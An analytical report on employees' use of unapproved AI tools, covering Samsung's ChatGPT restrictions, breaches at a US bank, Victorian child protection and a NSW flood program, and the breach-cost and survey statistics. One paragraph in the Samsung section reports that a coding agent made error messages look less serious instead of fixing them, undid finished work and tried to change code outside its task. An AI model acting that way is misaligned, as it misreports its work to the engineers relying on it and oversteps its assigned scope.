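Reports disagree about whether the ban covered DS. Song (2026), in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'… Samsung, SK, LG*, described a "blanket ban" on outside AI services after the leak. But Kim, writing within days of the memo, cited company officials who said that DS was sharply curtailing the use of these tools without banning them entirely. Kim's version is probably right for May 2023, because it is specific and came from people at the company at the time. DS may have tightened its rules later.

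The strictest rules therefore applied to DX, the division with no reported leak. By Jeong's account, DX was still blocking ChatGPT in March, so the memo may mainly have extended an existing block to other chatbots, to personal devices at work and to what staff typed at home.

The rule about home use was the hardest to enforce because it covered personal phones outside Samsung's network. Samsung relied on the threat of dismissal to deter staff.

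### Three years with an in-house model

Samsung called the restriction temporary and promised tools of its own. In June 2023 DS announced that it would introduce a language model at least as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. It planned a basic service for December and a search tool with company knowledge for February 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Introduce Customized AI Replacing ChatGPT Within This Year*. The service would cover nine kinds of work, including translation, meeting minutes and market analysis. The same article reports that staff wanted to use tools like ChatGPT and that someone had uploaded the contents of internal emails, an incident that is not among Jeong's three.

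Samsung also developed its own generative AI model, Gauss, and encouraged employees to use it while restricting outside services. For DX staff this arrangement lasted just over three years. There is no public measure of how Gauss compared with the chatbots employees could use at home, or of how many employees found it good enough. This information would be useful because the decision model would predict a lot of hidden use if Gauss was clearly worse.

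### The 2026 opening

In April and May 2026 Samsung had 2,500 employees test Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to assess how useful the services were in practice, and asked which they preferred. It announced the results only in general terms, in a statement covered by The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. Samsung has not said whether it also checked what employees typed into the services, which could have shown whether they were still leaking confidential information, as in 2023.

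DX opened all three services, including the business version of Gemini, to its staff on 12 June. Employees had to complete security training first and could then choose whichever service suited their work, according to Digital Today. Samsung kept Gauss, which it had connected to its internal systems.

Samsung said the change would help staff work faster and give them more choice. Herald Business reported that Roh Tae-moon, the head of DX, called it "a starting point for fundamentally changing the way we work". Samsung did not say that employees had been secretly using outside chatbots, so the change isn't evidence that they had evaded the ban. The company may have decided that its own model was no longer enough.

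On 21 June OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, its agent for writing, reviewing and debugging code, would be available to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX employees worldwide. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes this as one of OpenAI's largest deployments. In 2023 an engineer who gave ChatGPT a faulty program risked dismissal, but three years later Samsung was paying for a product designed to debug code. The main difference is that Samsung now has a contract and managed accounts.

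### When the chip division regained access

It is much harder to date the return of these tools to DS, where the incidents had happened. The reports from June 2026 conflict:

- On 11 June Samsung said that DS had not settled on a schedule for outside AI services, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*.
- A day later Song reported that DS was already using Claude and planned to add ChatGPT that month and Gemini by the end of the year.
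- TechBriefly (2026) gave 12 June as the date when DS opened access to ChatGPT.
- On 16 June Song (2026), in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, still described DS as working to adopt both of those services.
- On 22 June Han (2026), in *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'*, expected the rollout to reach DS in the future.

Most of these accounts are consistent if Claude arrived first and only in parts of the division. System LSI, Samsung's chip-design business, was using the coding agent Claude Code by the summer and reportedly cut a month-long verification job to about two days, according to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*. The Korea Times may have been describing a launch across the whole division. OpenAI's announcement covers DS staff in Korea but is worded as a plan with no start date. TechBriefly's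 date is the hardest to accept, because Song's report four days later contradicts it.

The table shows the most likely sequence.

| Date | Chips (DS) | Phones and appliances (DX) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 March 2023 | ChatGPT blocked | ChatGPT blocked |
| From 11 March 2023 | ChatGPT allowed with a warning, later with a 1,024-byte limit | ChatGPT blocked |
| From 28 April 2023 | Use sharply curtailed | Chatbots banned at work, and company data banned from them elsewhere |
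| 12 June 2026 | Claude in use in at least part of the division | ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude open to trained staff |
| 21 June 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex announced for staff in Korea, starting date unclear | ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex announced for staff worldwide |

The name "Samsung" adds to the confusion because it can also mean the whole group. The group's IT services company, Samsung SDS, separately announced Claude Enterprise for about 70,000 employees at 20 affiliates.

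DS is also still pursuing its own model. In September 2026 it agreed to develop one for chip design and manufacturing with the French company Mistral AI, using DS's own technical data, as reported by 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 AI와 반도체 특화 AI 개발…설계·제조 혁신*.

### What nobody has counted

Samsung's case shows that a company can permit a chatbot, warn its staff and still lose confidential code within three weeks, but not how often this happens. Samsung did not publish the number of DS employees who used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the three incidents it found could mean one user in a hundred or one in ten thousand. It may also have missed other incidents.

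The cost of the incidents is also unknown. None of these reports identifies a competitor that obtained the code or a customer that left because of the leak. The case is therefore weak evidence of financial damage, though a chipmaker might never learn that a rival had seen its yield data.

Samsung's three years of restrictions could have shown how employees respond to a ban, a threat of dismissal and eventually an in-house alternative. The company presumably has network records from before and after each change, but it has not published figures on attempts to reach blocked sites or a survey of what staff did on their own phones. Its experience therefore doesn't show whether bans work or lead employees to use chatbots secretly.

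The managed accounts Samsung introduced in 2026 address some of what went wrong. The security training requirement is less reassuring because the engineers in 2023 had also received a warning, although a course may well work better than a notice. Samsung was still preparing detailed policies for different jobs when it opened the services.

The behavior of AI tools is now a concern alongside leaks. At System LSI, Claude Code sometimes made error messages look less serious instead of fixing the errors, undid finished work and tried to change code outside its task, according to TechSpot. Samsung's engineers therefore review its output before it can affect a wider chip design. That review uses some of the time the tool saves, and engineers with a deadline may be tempted to skip it.

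## Harm in other incidents and in breach-cost studies

Samsung has published almost nothing about its 2023 leak. Listed companies and public bodies often have less choice about what they disclose, and official documents now describe three other incidents, at a small American bank, a child protection service in the Australian state of Victoria and a flood recovery agency in New South Wales. At the bank and the flood recovery agency, someone certainly put personal information into an AI tool the employer had not approved, and in the Victorian case someone very probably did. There is no record of anyone misusing the information afterwards, and the clearest damage came from text that ChatGPT generated.

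### The bank employee's presentation

On 5 May 2026, Community Bank, which has branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia, learned that someone had processed customer information with an unauthorized AI application. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, decided on 7 May that the incident was material, meaning important enough for investors to know about, and notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 11 May. The notice, *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), confirmed the disclosure of names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, but did not mention an employee. It also omitted the number of customers and the name of the application, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) pointed out.

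In June, Pape (2026) reported in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that an employee had uploaded the data, and that the bank said it had reached the vendor before a model could train on it. According to Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI*, the employee used a personal account on a personal device while preparing a presentation, although the bank already offered an approved AI tool.

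The bank had an approved tool, but an employee used an unapproved one anyway. It is unclear from these accounts whether the approved tool was slower or less capable, or whether it would have accepted the file, so the case is not a direct test of the speed explanation. But it is evidence against the idea that a company only has to provide a tool. Presentations rarely need Social Security numbers, so the employee may have uploaded the whole file because that was easier than removing the unneeded columns, and a faster chatbot would not change that habit.

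Because the employee used a personal device, the bank's best chance to intervene was probably earlier, when the file left its systems. The company didn't explain in its SEC notice how the file left or how it discovered the upload. It promised stronger controls and more monitoring. It called the application "unauthorized", which implied that staff needed approval for such tools, but it didn't quote the rule.

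The company judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, but expected no material effect on its finances. Its next results were consistent with that expectation. CB Financial Services (2026) reported net income of $4.3 million for the second quarter, up from $3.9 million in the first, and management did not mention the incident when explaining the figures. Contracted services cost $54,000 more than a year earlier, which the company attributed to outsourced information security. Even if the incident caused the entire increase, that would equal just over 1% of the quarter's profit. Legal costs may come later, and the bank's accounts don't include the time customers spend checking their credit records.

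### A court report and a doll

The fullest of the three accounts is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). OVIC regulates privacy in the state's public sector. In about September 2023, a worker at the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. Judges rely on these reports when they decide whether a child needs protection. The child in this case was very young, and the parents faced charges for sexual offences that were not against the child.

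The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later cited the same doll in the parents' favour, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also contained American spelling and some nonsensical sentences, and it referred to violent sexual behaviour as "alleged misconduct". Overall, it understated the danger to the child.

The worker's team manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week after the department submitted it, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer noticed the odd language and suspected ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change any decision the department or the court made about the child.

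The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded from indirect evidence, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other details about the child, the parents and a carer. Names appeared throughout the passages that looked machine-written, and removing and restoring them would have taken up much of the time saved. Colleagues also recalled the worker typing in clients' names while demonstrating the tool. The department still maintains that nobody can confirm this. OVIC is probably right, but the conversation history that could have settled the matter was in the worker's ChatGPT account, and the worker had resigned.

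The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, such as American spelling and what the reviewers called overly positive language. These are weak clues, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether they pointed to a chatbot or to ordinary poor practice. OVIC examined nine of the cases and agreed with the department that none was as serious as the first.

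The department's access logs are firmer evidence, but they recorded only visits to the ChatGPT website, not what anyone typed. Nearly 900 of roughly 7,000 employees, or almost 13%, opened the site on department devices between July and December 2023. In April 2024, the department's chief information officer emailed all of these employees to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied. They mentioned harmless uses such as translation and writing an Outlook macro, but ten voluntary replies are weak evidence of what the other 890 or so did.

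At the time, the department had a general technology policy and courses on privacy and security, but no rule about AI tools. It had briefed managers on the risks in May 2023 and expected them to pass this on. It could block websites but had not blocked any chatbots. On 25 October it issued guidance telling staff not to enter client information into public AI tools, but the worker had already written the report. OVIC describes no approved chatbot the worker could have used, so the approved route was presumably to write the report unaided. That fits the speed explanation fairly well, although the worker also wanted more polished writing.

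OVIC held the department responsible, because it had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. It ordered the department to:

- forbid child protection staff to use outside AI text tools in their work;
- block fifteen named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by 5 November 2024 and keep them blocked until 5 November 2026;
- search regularly for similar tools to block;
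- keep the same staff off Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software;
- report on how well these measures worked every six months.

OVIC's objection went beyond private logins, because it also covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which an employer can supply through managed accounts. The department's secretary, Peta McCannon, accepted the breaches and acknowledged that poorly checked output from "even secure and sanctioned" AI tools could threaten data quality. With a managed account, the department could have controlled what happened to the family's information, but the model could still have produced the same sentence about the doll and the same manager could still have signed it.

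### The flood victims' spreadsheet

After the 2022 floods in northern New South Wales, the state set up a program to buy back flood-prone homes or help owners rebuild or raise them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, which runs the program, uploaded a spreadsheet about applicants to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*, from iTnews, gives the first public estimate of up to 3,000 people affected. Forensic analysts later reduced the estimate to 2,031. The file held names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no bank details or passport numbers.

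The authority had not authorized ChatGPT, but its public account doesn't include the wording of any rule in force that March. An independent review later called for stronger policies, which suggests that the existing ones were weak. The account also leaves out how the authority discovered the upload, why the worker made it and whether staff had an approved AI tool, so the incident doesn't help test the speed explanation.

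The NSW Reconstruction Authority case is much more informative about what happens after an upload. The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, told a hearing that formal notification came on 7 July, nearly four months after the upload. Residents were told in October. According to The Lismore App, the worker had used a personal account, so the authority had to ask for the file. The worker first handed over the wrong files, and the authority had to ask several more times. With a managed account and full logs, the authority could have looked the file up itself, but some delay would have remained, since the review also found that it needed clearer lines of decision-making. The authority published its entry in the public register of breaches on 26 March 2026, just over a year after the upload (NSW Reconstruction Authority, 2026).

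The authority has found no evidence that the data is publicly available or that a third party has accessed it, and considers the risk of misuse low. "Third party" must mean someone other than OpenAI, which had received the file. Searches of the internet and the dark web cannot find a copy that someone has kept private. The authority's view still seems reasonable, because the worker sent the file to one company rather than posting it publicly.

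Since then the authority has limited manual downloads from its grants software and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. The download limit may be more useful, because it also reduces what a worker could transfer to a personal device.

### Kinds of harm

The three incidents involved different kinds of harm, although people often call them all "data breaches". The evidence varies by kind of harm.

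| Kind of harm | Community Bank | Victorian child protection | New South Wales flood program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to an AI provider | Confirmed | Found on the balance of probabilities | Confirmed for 2,031 people |
| Legal consequences | The bank had to notify customers and deal with regulators | Serious breach of two privacy principles, which the department accepted | The authority reported the breach to the state's privacy commissioner |
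| Misuse by someone else | None reported | None reported | No evidence found |
| Wrong output in a decision | None reported | Reached the court but did not change the outcome | None reported |
| Loss of records | Not reported | The employer could not see the conversation | The employer had to get the file from the worker |

Data is disclosed as soon as the provider receives it. Deleting it afterwards reduces the risk, so the bank's quick call to the vendor was probably worth making. But customers have to trust that no copy remains, and they can't change their dates of birth if one does.

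An organization can break the law without anyone misusing the data. The regulator OVIC warns in *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) that entering personal information into a public tool may breach the state's principles on disclosure and security. It may also breach the principle on sending data across borders, because the provider will probably store the information outside Victoria. A finding of a breach is good evidence that an employer failed in its duty, but not that anyone lost money. People can still suffer without losing money. In the child protection case, the mother, father and carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed when they heard about the disclosure.

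Wrong output can cause harm even when no confidential information leaves the organization. The Victorian worker could have removed every name and still received a misleading assessment. Secrecy probably made the error harder to catch, since a manager who knows that a chatbot drafted a report may read it more suspiciously. But it isn't clear whether this manager knew. The worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months, possibly longer.

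When an employee uses a personal account, the employer has no record of the conversation and can't easily tell how bad the other harm is. The Victorian department could not establish what the worker had typed, and the New South Wales authority needed forensic analysts to work out whom to notify. The lack of a record is itself a harm, even if nobody misuses the data.

### How IBM and Ponemon study breaches

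Three incidents can show how harm occurs, but not how often it occurs or what it usually costs. The most often quoted figures on this come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the research, which IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour. This is a reason to look closely at how IBM words the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

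For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied 602 organizations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, across 16 countries and regions. It drew on 3,558 interviews, about six per organization. The 2025 edition covered 600 organizations. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) puts the number of people interviewed that year at more than 34,652, which is probably a misprint because it would mean about 58 per organization.

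| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organizations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Average cost of a breach worldwide | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Share involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Organizations without a finished AI policy | 63% | 68% |

In the 2025 edition, breaches at organizations with a high level of shadow AI also cost about $670,000 more on average than breaches at those with little or none. The difference is about 15% of that year's average breach cost.

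These figures often appear beside a different one from IBM (2026), which announced that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average. In these attacks, criminals use AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malicious software, so they can happen to a company whose staff have never used AI tools. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) adds to the confusion because it gives $6 million as the average for all breaches.

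The averages are also a poor guide to the cost of any single incident. A breach of average cost would have wiped out Community Bank's profit for the quarter, but the company's results show no sign of a loss on that scale.

### What the 43% is a share of

Press reports differ on what the 43% is a share of. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI. Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* describes it as the share of all security breaches, up from 20% the year before. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) treats the sample as 602 breaches, one for each organization, and 43% of those would be about 259. But IBM also reported that just over 20% of the organizations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. If the 43% referred only to incidents in a group of that size, it would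 represent just over 50 cases.

IBM bases some of its headline figures on only part of its sample. In its *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), 97% of organizations that had had an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure does not apply to the whole sample or to all companies.

Sources also describe the policy figure differently. The same IBM article describes the 63% as having no AI governance policies in place, while Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025) says these organizations either had no policy or were still developing one. Emerging Europe reports the two groups separately for 2026, when 35% of organizations had no policy and 33% were working on one. Nearly half of the organizations without a finished policy that year were therefore developing one.

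Under either reading of the 43%, every organization in the calculation had already had a breach, so the figure does not mean that 43% of all companies have had a breach through shadow AI. "Involving" is also vague, since it could mean that an employee's upload caused the incident or only that investigators came across an unapproved tool while looking into something else.

### Why breached firms can't reveal the risk per user

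Ponemon's sample leaves out companies where employees used unapproved tools without a breach, so it can't be used to estimate what share of shadow AI users cause one. A company needs that figure to decide how much to worry about shadow AI.

Suppose that 100 companies in a country were breached and that shadow AI played a part in 43 of the breaches. If employees used unapproved tools at 1,000 companies, the risk for each of those companies was 4.3%. If they used them at 10,000, it was 0.43%. A study of the 100 breached companies would produce the same 43% in both cases. To calculate the risk per employee, a researcher would also need to know how many people at each company used the tools and how often.

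The rise from 20% to 43% is also hard to interpret. If 20 of 100 breaches involve shadow AI and the other 80 stay the same, the number involving shadow AI must triple, to about 60, for the share to reach 43%. The share would also reach 43% if the shadow AI breaches stayed at 20 and the others fell to about 27. Companies may also have become more likely to ask about chatbots when they investigate a breach. Some real increase seems likely because more people now use AI at work, but that wouldn't mean each use had become more dangerous.

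The $670,000 figure is the difference between the average breach costs of two groups of companies. The groups may differ in other ways, so the gap may not all be due to shadow AI. Both sources nevertheless use causal language. Daily Security Review's *IBM Finds “AI Oversight Gap” in Organizations That Suffered AI-Related Breaches* says that shadow AI "added" this amount to the cost of a breach, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) describes covert use as one of the things "driving up breach costs".

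A small difference in the two groups' shares of American companies could alone produce a gap of this size. ASIS International put the average cost of an American breach in 2025 at $10.2 million. Suppose that breaches elsewhere averaged $3.8 million and that shadow AI had no effect on cost. If American companies made up 20% of the group with high shadow AI and 10% of the other group, the averages would be $5.08 million and $4.44 million. The difference is $640,000, nearly all of IBM's figure. These shares are invented, and the real ones may be quite different.

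Poor management could have a similar effect. A company that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may also not know where its customer data is, and would then take longer to contain any breach. Causation could also run the other way, because a large and expensive breach leads to a longer investigation, which gives investigators more time to find unapproved tools.

Shadow AI may still cause some of the extra cost. The New South Wales authority had to pay specialists to reconstruct an upload that a managed account might have recorded automatically, and other employers presumably face similar bills. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to choose companies before any breach, record how much unapproved AI each one used, follow them for several years, and compare those of similar size, industry and country.

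That study would also miss some harm, because companies can report only the incidents they know about. The Victorian department found out about the court report because a lawyer thought the language was strange. If ChatGPT had written in the department's usual style, the report might still be in the court's files.

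## What workers and managers say in surveys

Breach studies can't show how many employees use unapproved AI, so academics, pollsters and software companies have surveyed them. Their estimates range from about a fifth of employees to two thirds, and one company's figures are consistent with more than 80% under a broad definition. Much of the difference depends on who answered, how the question defined unapproved use, and whether the percentage includes people who never use AI.

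### The Melbourne study

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, with funding from the university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each country from online panels and matched them to the population by age, gender and region.

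The questions about work went only to the 32,352 people who had jobs. Almost a quarter of them were self-employed or owned a business, so they had no employer's rules to break.

The researchers asked "how often do you intentionally use AI tools" at work, and 58% answered at least every few months, which the researchers defined as regular use. Only 31% used AI at least weekly, and 27% never did. Each country had roughly the same number of respondents, so the 58% is closer to an average across countries than to a share of the world's workers. Regular use was 49% in advanced economies and 72% in emerging ones.

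People who used AI at work then saw a list of behaviours under the question "At your work, how often have you…". The table shows four of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| Uploaded company information into a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Avoided revealing the use of AI | 39% | 19% | 42% |
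| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% |

In the study, 44% of workers who use AI said they had broken policy, and 61% said they had avoided revealing their use. Both figures include people who answered "rarely". If everyone who used AI at all answered the policy question, about 32% of all workers in the sample had broken policy, and about 23% had done so at least sometimes.

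Hiding AI use is different from breaking a rule. An employee may use the company's own chatbot and not mention it for fear of looking lazy. Fifty-six percent had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it, so some of them were presumably breaking rules without realizing it.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that behaviour such as uploading sensitive information to public tools was most common among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, at 67%. The figure was 56% where a policy guided generative AI use, 38% among people who didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective.

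These figures are weak evidence that bans increase uploading, because employees who obey a ban stop using AI and are no longer counted. Suppose 20 of the 100 employees at a company with a ban still use AI, and 67% of those 20 upload company information. That is about 13 people. At a company with no policy, 60 of 100 employees might use AI, and if 33% of them upload company information, that is about 20 people. The company with the ban then has fewer people uploading, even though the rate among its AI users is twice as high. A company may also have introduced its ban because staff were already uploading too much.

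Employers' rules seem to stop some people from using AI. Of the workers who never used AI, 14% said one reason was that their employer had not approved or allowed it. These workers made up nearly 4% of the work sample.

### Surveys by companies

In December 2025 and January 2026, the computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organizations with at least 1,000 staff. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's influence, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Lenovo's own announcement puts the share working beyond IT oversight at "up to one third". Its title is *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*, but in the text 70% is the share of employees who use AI every week.

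PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, commissioned a survey of 1,250 office professionals in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia in April 2026. They worked outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of those who had ever used AI for work, 66% said they had used AI tools even though they believed company policy did not allow it. The title of the results, PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), is misleading because it presents the figure as a share of all office professionals. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, a post on PagerDuty's blog, gives the figure first for all office professionals and later for AI users.

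Treating the 66% as a share of all the office professionals, rather than of those who use AI, probably makes little difference here. PagerDuty also reports that 88% of the office professionals had shared work-related information with public AI tools, so nearly all of them must have used AI. If 88% of them are users, 66% of users is about 58% of the whole sample. If only half of a workforce used AI, the same mistake would make the figure twice as high as it should be.

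BlackFog, a security company, commissioned a survey in November 2025 of 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States at companies with more than 500 staff. The survey found that 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved (BlackFog, 2026). Cybernews, a security news site, surveyed 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025, and 59% said they used such tools, according to MarketingProfs.

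| Survey | Percentage of whom? | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Workers in 47 countries who use AI | Ever used AI against policy | 44% |
| Lenovo | Staff of large organizations in 12 countries | AI use outside IT's oversight | 20% to 33% |
| PagerDuty | Office staff of large companies who have used AI for work | Ever used AI believing it was not allowed | 66% |
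| BlackFog | Staff of larger British and American companies | Use of tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Cybernews | Employed American adults | Use of tools the employer has not approved | 59% |

Several of these companies benefit if customers find shadow AI alarming. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) points out that BlackFog sells products to prevent unauthorized data transfers, and Lenovo's announcement also advertises a managed security service for company laptops. This commercial interest shows more clearly in the headlines than in the data. It doesn't explain most of the differences between their estimates, since Lenovo has as much to sell as the others and published the lowest one.

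### A check against overall use

Surveys of overall AI use at work set an upper limit on the share of workers who use unapproved tools, since the total includes them. Surveys that recruit people at random are best for this purpose, because members of commercial online panels may be keener on technology than their colleagues.

As of August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Gallup, a polling company that recruits its panel by random sampling. Another nationally representative American survey found similar levels of use for generative AI alone. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of employed adults under 65 used it for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier.

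Cybernews estimated that 59% of employed Americans were using unapproved AI in August 2025, but Gallup found only 53% using any AI a year later. Some people may not have counted AI features in ordinary software when they answered Gallup, but 59% is still hard to believe for the American workforce as a whole.

The other company surveys also reached unusually heavy users. Among BlackFog's respondents, 86% used AI at least weekly. Only 1% of Lenovo's respondents never used AI for work, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The results may still be accurate for office staff at large companies, who may well use AI more than nurses or builders do, but they are a poor guide to workers in general.

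Multiplying Gallup's 53% by the share of AI users who have broken policy gives a rough share of all American employees who have done so. The Melbourne study's 44% gives 23%, and PagerDuty's 66% gives 35%. Between a quarter and a third is therefore a reasonable guess for the share who have knowingly used AI against their employer's rules. This guess relies on rates from other countries and from large companies, and it leaves out people who use tools that no rule mentions.

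### One workforce, three headlines

The effect of definitions is easier to see with an invented company of 1,000 employees whose behaviour is fully known:

| What they do | Employees |
|---|---|
| Don't use AI for work | 400 |
| Use only the company's managed accounts | 300 |
| Use the approved chatbot through a personal account | 60 |
| Use a tool that no policy mentions | 120 |
| Use a prohibited tool | 120 |

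In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 120 use an AI tool the company prohibits. If a pollster asks all 1,000 whether they use one and everyone answers honestly, the survey will report 12%.

A second survey asks all 1,000 employees whether they use an AI tool the company has not approved. The 120 people who use prohibited tools say yes, and so do the 120 whose tools no policy mentions. The 60 who use the company's chatbot through personal accounts truthfully say no, because the company has approved the chatbot, though not their accounts. The headline figure is 24%.

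A third pollster asks only the 600 AI users whether they use any tool or account that the company did not provide or approve. Of these, 300 say yes, so the pollster reports 50%. All three pollsters are right, but a company comparing their results over three years might conclude that shadow AI had quadrupled.

BlackFog found that 49% of respondents used unsanctioned AI tools and 34% used free versions of company-approved tools. A free version normally means an account the employer doesn't manage, which is also shadow AI in the strict sense. It is unclear how many people are in both groups, so the total could be anywhere from 49%, if everyone using free versions also uses unsanctioned tools, to 83%, if none of them do.

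Many employees also work at organizations with no AI policy. LexisNexis (2026), which sells legal and business information services, found that 53% of professionals used generative AI without formal approval. But 28% of them said their organization had no policy on it, and 42% weren't sure whether one existed. Someone at an organization with no policy may have had nobody to ask for approval. Rocking Robots' *Shadow AI at work* reports that in the Cybernews survey, 23% of employers had no official guidelines.

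Using a free tool doesn't prove that the use is unapproved, either. The market research firm IDC (2025) found that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work and another 17% used tools they paid for privately. IDC calls this "unauthorized AI adoption", but some employers let staff use free chatbots. In the Melbourne study, 70% of AI users used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so some used both.

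Dishonest answers are harder to correct for. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that people tend to give socially acceptable answers, so the true rates may be higher. In the invented company, if a third of the 120 people with prohibited tools denied using them, the first headline figure would fall from 12% to 8%. Network logs avoid this problem, but they don't record what people do on their own phones.

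Some respondents may overreport. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of those who used AI against the rules said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would be nearly a third of all AI users in the sample. Large companies have probably not disciplined that many people for using chatbots, so some respondents may have answered without reading the questions carefully or counted a reminder from their manager as a warning.

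### Ninety percent of companies

In a widely quoted comparison, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by MIT's NANDA project, reported that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to an AI model, while workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. Both figures are shares of companies, not of workers. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, but they did not randomly sample companies or workers.

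A company can count towards the 90% even if very few of its staff use personal tools. Suppose that each employee has a 5% chance of using one, independently of the others. In a company of 50 people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

So 92% of such companies would have at least one worker using a personal tool, even though 95% of their workers did not. The MIT figure is equally consistent with nearly every worker using one. It shows that many companies have workers who use personal tools, which was already likely, but not what share of workers in each company do.

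If the 40% of companies that had bought a subscription and the 90% whose staff used personal tools come from the same sample, the two groups must overlap by at least 30% of the sample. That means at least three quarters of the companies with a subscription still had staff using personal tools. The approved tool might have been worse, or the company might have bought licences for only a few people. Some of the companies without a subscription may also have allowed personal tools.

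### The reasons employees give

In the BlackFog survey, 60% of respondents agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. 49% used such tools, so at least 11% of the sample held this view without using the tools themselves.

Employees who often use AI report saving time. In the Gallup article *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. The tracker that Nordqvist describes estimates the time saved at 2.2% of all working hours. That averages nearly two hours in a 40-hour week for each of the 45.2% who use generative AI. An employee with no approved tool would give up about that much time by following the rules.

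In the Lenovo survey, 22% of AI users said their employer did not provide AI tools. BlackFog found that 63% of its respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when the company offered no approved option. Other employees have approved tools but find them too limited. PagerDuty reports that 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of company-approved tools, and that half had used personal devices to complete work with AI.

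Of the people in PagerDuty's survey who had used AI for work, 89% had first used an AI tool in their personal life and then brought it to work. When asked why, 45% of them said they had seen clear ways to be more efficient. But 40% said their organization had formally approved or introduced AI tools, so bringing a tool from home doesn't always break company rules.

In the Melbourne data, 63% of people with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46% of those without it, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. This doesn't fit well with the popular explanation that shadow AI comes from a lack of training, though 31% of AI users in the Lenovo survey did say their employer provided none. The Melbourne measure includes relying on unchecked output as well as breaking policy, and the training may have been a general course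 that never mentioned company rules. People who seek out training may also be bolder users to begin with. Still, a company has little reason, based on these figures, to expect that teaching staff to use AI will by itself keep them on approved tools.

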